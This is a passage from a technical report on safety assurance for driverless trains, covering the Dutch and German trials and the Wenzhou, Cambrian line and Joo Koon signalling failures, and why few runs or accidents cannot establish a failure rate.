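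Simulated images can make a camera system seem better than it is. Jousselin and Bourhis found that their simulated images were cleaner and more uniform than real ones in good conditions, and less realistic at night and in heavy rain, when the camera most needs testing. Gruteser and colleagues used real images but picked them at random to match the simulated signals, so they never tested the camera on a single approach from start to finish.

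More simulation runs would help answer some of these questions but, like hours in service, can't realistically demonstrate SIL 4. Even if all 500 runs of a controller had been safe, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about six runs in a thousand end in danger. Simulation is much better at finding a fault, such as the rejected stop signal, than at showing that none remain. Jousselin and Bourhis consider calibration and validation with field data essential before any operational use.

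## Trials and accidents on real railways

Field data on driverless trains outside metros is still scarce. In 2025 a Dutch passenger train drove itself between two towns on a line it shared with ordinary traffic, and in 2026 a German consortium demonstrated a train that leaves its siding without a driver. Both projects put their new safety checks on board the train. Much of the evidence on trackside checks comes from accidents. At Wenzhou in China, on the Cambrian line in Wales and at Joo Koon in Singapore, trains kept running after signalling equipment outside the train lost information it needed.

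### A driverless train between Hengelo and Enschede

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dutch trial. The operator NS and the manufacturer CAF fitted a passenger train with cameras, a laser scanner (LiDAR) and GoA4 software. Between June and September 2025 the train ran without passengers over the 8 km from Hengelo to Enschede and in the yards beside both stations. It completed 49 driverless runs, covering about 392 km in 9 hours 45 minutes.

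Three people rode along on every run. A safety driver and a test ride supervisor could each stop the train, and a test leader carried out the test plan. For some runs, a remote driver also sat in a control centre in Utrecht, 116 km away.

The line has lineside signals and an older Dutch protection system instead of ETCS. The on-board software converted each signal and obstacle into a limit. It placed an end of authority in front of a person on the track, and created a temporary speed restriction if the person stood a little to the side. ATO received only the strictest combination of limits, so it needed no changes and braked for a person as it would for a red signal. A trackside system can send an end of authority or a temporary speed restriction by radio, but here the train generated them itself.

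| Condition | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Object between the rails or within 0.5 m of the track | Stop before it |
| Object between 0.5 and 1.5 m from the track | Slow down until past it |
| Obstacle less than 15 m ahead | Full service brake |
| Perception system connected but faulty | Full service brake |
| Connection to the perception or positioning system lost | Emergency brake |

The team first tried these rules in a private yard at Amersfoort. The stationary train did not start when someone was in front of it. When moving, it slowed for a person in the outer zone and sped up again afterwards, and it stopped for a person standing half a metre from the track. In the yard at Enschede, the team put a mannequin on the track and let the train approach at up to 20 km/h. On other runs the obstacle was a buffer stop or a train waiting to be coupled.

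Early in the trial, safety drivers had to intervene as the train approached obstacles. After the team fixed the software, the train always stopped at least 15 m away, and Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacle. When a perception computer failed or the train lost its position, the full service brake came on and the train could not move until the fault cleared.

Most false alarms came from people standing near the platform edge but behind the safety line, and from trains on the next track in a curve. As a result, the train often slowed down at stations. This loses time but is safer than missing a real hazard.

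The trial also tested parts of the restart. The software keeps a stop in force for some time after an obstacle disappears, which would help with a flickering sensor, but Braakman and colleagues don't say how long the wait lasts. The software then lifts the stop without anyone's approval. At the intermediate station, ATO sometimes failed to resume until the safety driver moved the train by hand. The remote driver could stop the train, take control and drive on, even after the software had ordered a stop because of a fault.

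The Dutch software worked out the train's starting position from a digital map of the balises, so a driver didn't have to take the train to its first balise. This succeeded on every day of the driverless running tests. ATO used the position to drive the train, but a trackside system that releases track based on a train's position would need much stronger assurance.

### How far ahead the cameras could detect a person

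In good daylight, the stereo camera used on the moving train detected people consistently up to 50 m away, and trains and buffer stops up to 70 m. The LiDAR unit, which the team tested mainly with the train standing still, added about 20 m to each range.

Braakman and colleagues assume a reaction delay of 1 s and braking at 1.1 m/s². The calculated stopping distance is then 20 m from 20 km/h, 50 m from 34 km/h and 247 m from 80 km/h. They conclude that the system can be used at speeds up to 34 km/h. At that speed, though, the train stops just as it reaches the person. To keep the 15 m gap, it would have to stop within 35 m, which limits its speed to about 28 km/h.

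The train went much faster on the main line. Braakman and colleagues give its top speed as 125 km/h in some places and 80 km/h in another. Even at 80 km/h, a train that detects a person 50 m ahead covers 22 m before the brakes act and hits the person at about 75 km/h, so the obstacle detection could hardly have helped over most of the 8 km.

They suggest considering a 30 km/h limit outside the yards and stations, which would reduce efficiency, or adding detectors beside the track. Trackside detectors would help most at curves and level crossings. The route has three crossings that no signal protects. A detector at a crossing could report a stuck car while the train is still 2 km away, and the trackside system could then shorten the train's movement authority early enough for ordinary braking.

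### What a few runs can establish

The Dutch trial showed that a converted train can drive from a yard to a platform in mixed traffic, couple to another train and shut itself down. The first week of driverless running also exposed many faults, and their causes were hard to trace because several systems had changed at once. Maintenance work was also altering the line while the team was still correcting its infrastructure data, a problem that laboratory tests could easily have missed.

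A few runs provide little evidence of how often something goes wrong. The team made at least ten runs with mannequins. If the train detected the mannequin in all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even that figure doesn't apply to a child in dark clothes, because the mannequin wore an adult-sized reflective vest. All the tests took place in daylight, mostly in dry weather, and the team deliberately excluded emergencies and equipment failures on the line.

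The obstacle-recognition software was a neural network trained on 8,835 images and checked on 600 others, all recorded during tests with the same train. It missed some obstacles in the 600 images, mainly distant ones and people or vehicles in groups. None of these misses mattered on the runs, but the operator of a railway with crowded platforms would need to know how close a group must be before the software can distinguish the people in it.

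The trial lasted less than ten hours, but about 30 million hours would be needed to support a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Braakman and colleagues rate the core functions at level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, for good conditions and under supervision, and say that the system is not ready for operation.

### The German demonstration

The German project AutomatedTrain automates the same task, moving empty trains between a siding and a station. It ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million in federal funding. Siemens Mobility equipped one of its own Mireo trains. According to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026), the partners presented the project on 8 September 2026 at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau.

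*AutomatedTrain* (2026), Digitale Schiene Deutschland's handbook for the trade fair InnoTrans, describes a complete trip. The train prepares itself, runs its self-checks and reports to the control centre whether it is ready. On command, it drives to the platform at no more than 40 km/h, watching its own track, and later returns to the siding and shuts down. The testing took place at Siemens' Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre.

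Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), written while the partners were still fitting out the trains, describes how the train reacts to a detected object. An on-board computer calculates the braking distance to the object and sounds the horn. Depending on the zone the object is in, it then applies either the service brake through ATO or the emergency brake directly through the train's control system. The emergency command bypasses the ETCS unit, which saves time and makes approval easier. The design assumes full ETCS supervision, so the trackside still protects the train from other trains.

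The German design differs from the Dutch one in two ways. Because of the current standards, its developers had no plans at the end of 2025 for safety functions based on machine learning. The train reacts in the same way to every object on its track, without first deciding whether the object is a person. This removes the danger of mistaking a person for a bag, but the train stops for bags more often. After a stop, the Dutch train resumes once its sensors detect clear track, whereas the German train reports the situation to the control centre, where a person decides whether it restarts. The German developers consider human assessment quicker and more reliable than current technology.

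A second train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, carried almost the same sensors with different software from Bosch. It ran on the public network in "shadow mode", in which the software detects objects but has no control over the train. The driver remained responsible for the safety of the track, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's project web page, *AutomatedTrain*. Shadow mode is a good way to collect false alarms and missed objects over long distances, since the software's mistakes can't harm anyone, but it doesn't test how a train behaves once the software brakes it.

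Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* says the project proved that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. The tests support a narrower claim, since the train ran at low speed in a test centre and the design excluded level crossings and passengers. Neither Siemens nor Digitale Schiene Deutschland reports the number of runs, the detection range, the number of missed objects or false alarms, or whether safety staff rode on the Mireo. The Dutch report is much stronger evidence because it includes these details and describes what failed.

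### Wenzhou, 2011: occupied track recorded as clear

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning struck signalling equipment near Wenzhou South station on a Chinese high-speed line. According to the State Council's investigation, published that December, the strike blew a fuse in the unit that collected track data for the station's train control equipment. The data stopped updating, but the control equipment kept using the last readings from before the failure, when the track was clear.

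The lightning also damaged a track circuit, which uses the rails to detect trains and send them speed codes. Train D3115 received faulty codes there, braked automatically and stopped. Its driver needed more than seven minutes to restart it in a mode for running on sight. Meanwhile, a dispatcher had let train D301 leave the previous station, and the signalling gave it a clear line. D301 hit the back of D3115 at 99 km/h, killing 40 people and injuring 172.

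The check failed first, because the trackside treated the track as clear without current proof that it was. The slow restart made matters worse by keeping D3115 in the other train's path. A safer design would timestamp every reading and treat old ones as "occupied", much as ETPS would treat points as impassable after losing contact with them. GeoShield's simulated rerun tested a lost connection to the front train, which is easier to notice than a reading that looks normal but never changes.

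The investigation found serious design flaws in the control equipment and criticised how the railway ministry had approved it and how staff handled the failure. It called for tighter control over the development and approval of signalling. The government had already lowered speeds across the high-speed network in August 2011. Lower speeds make collisions less severe, but they do not make a train brake when it receives a false "clear".

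### The Cambrian line, 2017: speed limits lost in a restart

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used ETCS since 2011. Drivers see speed limits on a screen in the cab, and there are no lineside signals. In October 2017, the coastal branch had seven temporary speed restrictions, all protecting level crossings where people could not see an approaching train early enough.

RAIB's report traces the incident to a restart of the Radio Block Centre at about 23:10 on 19 October. The centre had detected a conflict between two authorities and restarted as a precaution. Its memory kept permanent speed limits through a restart but lost temporary ones. A second computer, GEST, should have resent the temporary limits, but it had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.

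Staff had a procedure for catching this. Before letting trains run, the signallers compared the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list. The two matched because the screen, which was supplied by the same failed program, still showed the data from before the restart. The program also unlocked the button for resuming service, which should have stayed locked.

The only visible clue was that the flags marking the restrictions all came back green at once. Normally they turned red, disappeared, and came back green one by one as each restriction loaded. Nobody had told the signallers to watch for this difference.

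The next morning, three trains ran over the branch and their drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02 a fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported the fault. Nobody was hurt. If people at a crossing can see 250 m along the line, they have 30 s to get clear of a train travelling at 30 km/h, but only 11 s at 80 km/h.

Both the restart and the check meant to make it safe failed. The Radio Block Centre met SIL 4, but GEST met only SIL 2, and the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to compensate for GEST's lower level. The check could work only if the signallers' screen received its data separately from the program that loaded the restrictions, but this was not a written requirement. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain built the program from them, probably without knowing that the two data paths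 had to be separate.

Nobody found the flaw in the later stages of approval either. The test of the GEST screen didn't include a program failure. An independent assessor raised a finding in the most serious category because it hadn't seen a full assessment of the French version on which GEST was based, but it closed the finding after reading a review by the French railway. The French project then changed its design so that temporary restrictions survived a restart, which happened to remove the flaw there. Ansaldo thought the same change was unnecessary in Wales because the signallers were checking the screen.

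After the incident, staff at first had to enter every restriction by hand whenever the system restarted, then send a test train to confirm them. Under a later procedure, they restart the system a second time and use a separate data recorder to verify that the restrictions have loaded. Maintenance staff also check daily that trains are being sent the restrictions, by testing the messages themselves instead of a screen. In March 2019 a software update removed the cause of that type of restart.

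RAIB made five recommendations, including one for a technical solution so that signallers would not have to verify the restrictions. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reported to RAIB in December 2020 that one had been implemented, in May 2021 that another had, and in March 2024 that the last two were closed.

### Joo Koon, 2017: a train that the signalling had lost

In 2017 Singapore was replacing the signalling on its East-West metro line with communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their positions by radio and the system keeps a protected zone, or "bubble", around each one. CBTC already controlled the western end of the line. Elsewhere, the old signalling controlled the trains while CBTC ran in the background. Trains switched between the two systems at Pioneer station.

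Land Transport Guru's *CBTC Implementation*, an enthusiasts' account that restates the findings of Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA), gives the sequence on 15 November:

1. As a train left its depot, a fault in its CBTC equipment stopped it from communicating. The system responded as designed and put a second kind of bubble around it, for an obstruction that can't report its position.
2. The train crossed a set of points that the supplier, Thales, had not yet adapted for CBTC. The passive system recorded these points as permanently moving and didn't carry the bubble across them.
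3. The old signalling went on protecting the train until it changed over at Pioneer. There the driver noticed the fault, and the control centre sent the train on to Joo Koon under manual control to let its passengers off.
4. At Joo Koon the driver opened the platform doors by hand, which closed the track to other trains. A second train, running automatically, stopped 36 m behind.
5. With the passengers off, the driver closed the doors, and the track reopened so that the first train could leave. CBTC treated the platform as empty and the second train moved off. About ten seconds later, it hit the first at around 16 km/h.

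A Straits Times (2017) graphic based on LTA information describes the same last step. The collision injured 37 people according to *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018), and 38 according to the LTA findings reported by Torque (2017). The hospitals discharged everyone within a week.

A check had already failed before the restart, when the system dropped the bubble without proof that the track was empty. The restart then turned this hidden error into a collision. The system treated the closing of the doors as grounds for admitting another train, but closed doors only showed that boarding had finished, not that the first train had left. ETPS is meant to keep such a train on record as an unresolved object, but the rules for these objects are unfinished, and Joo Koon shows why that matters.

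The second train's driver was the last safeguard. At the 18 km/h limit then in force, a train with an emergency brake of 1.2 m/s² stops in about 10 m once the brake acts, so 36 m left a few seconds to react. But the driver had no reason to expect danger, because staff didn't know that a train could lose its bubble (Khaw, 2018, *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). The minister at first told Parliament that the driver would have had to switch to manual mode before braking, but Torque reports the correction that the emergency brake also works in automatic mode. A person with a working stop button can therefore still be a weak safeguard if they have always been trained to believe that the automatic movement is safe.

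LTA's *Financial Penalties Imposed on SMRT for Two Rail Incidents* attributes the collision to the software rather than to the operator, SMRT. Thales modified the points' circuit the next day and promised to change the software so that a bubble crosses points regardless of their recorded state. From 20 November, SMRT ran the two parts of the line separately, with buses connecting them. Chua (2019), writing for LTA in *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different*, says that a simulation laboratory opened in Singapore in April 2018 and that the whole line has used CBTC since May 2018.

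The separation was the most certain remedy because it eliminated the changeover. Laboratory tests can find other faults before they affect passengers, but only if someone thinks to test the relevant combination, and Thales had not anticipated this one.

### Why three accidents don't give a failure rate

Investigators are good at finding causes because they can work backwards from a known result. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo, built a replica of the Cambrian system and reproduced the failure by corrupting its database. LTA, SMRT and Thales re-enacted the Joo Koon sequence on the line. Causes can still remain uncertain. On the Cambrian line, staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while getting trains running again, so RAIB could identify corruption only as the probable trigger. On the day of the Joo Koon collision, Astro Awani reported LTA's preliminary finding that the second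 train had mistaken the first for a three-car train and misjudged the distance. LTA's later findings centre on the lost bubble.

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of safe outcomes, and of the three cases, the Cambrian one comes closest to providing it. The Radio Block Centre was restarting 10 to 12 times a year at the time of the incident, and more often in earlier years. This implies at least 66 restarts between March 2011 and October 2017, with one known loss of speed restrictions. But an earlier loss could have gone unnoticed, since three of the four drivers on the morning of the incident reported nothing. A failure rate based on these numbers would also apply only to that version of the software on that line.

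The Joo Koon accident required a faulty train, an unadapted set of points and a connection between the passive and active systems. The points were there every day, but Thales had connected the two systems only the day before the accident. Until then, a new bubble would have formed around the faulty train at the changeover. After that, a fault on one train could start the sequence, and this happened within a day. Treating the accident as a rare coincidence and multiplying three small probabilities would have greatly underestimated the risk.

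Experience elsewhere doesn't establish the rate either. Chua notes that railways have adapted the same family of signalling for 86 metros in 40 countries, but that no two of these systems are identical. Chua uses these differences to argue that a collision in Hong Kong in March 2019, during tests of another Thales system, had different causes. The differences also limit how much we can infer about the software in Singapore from a clean record in another city.
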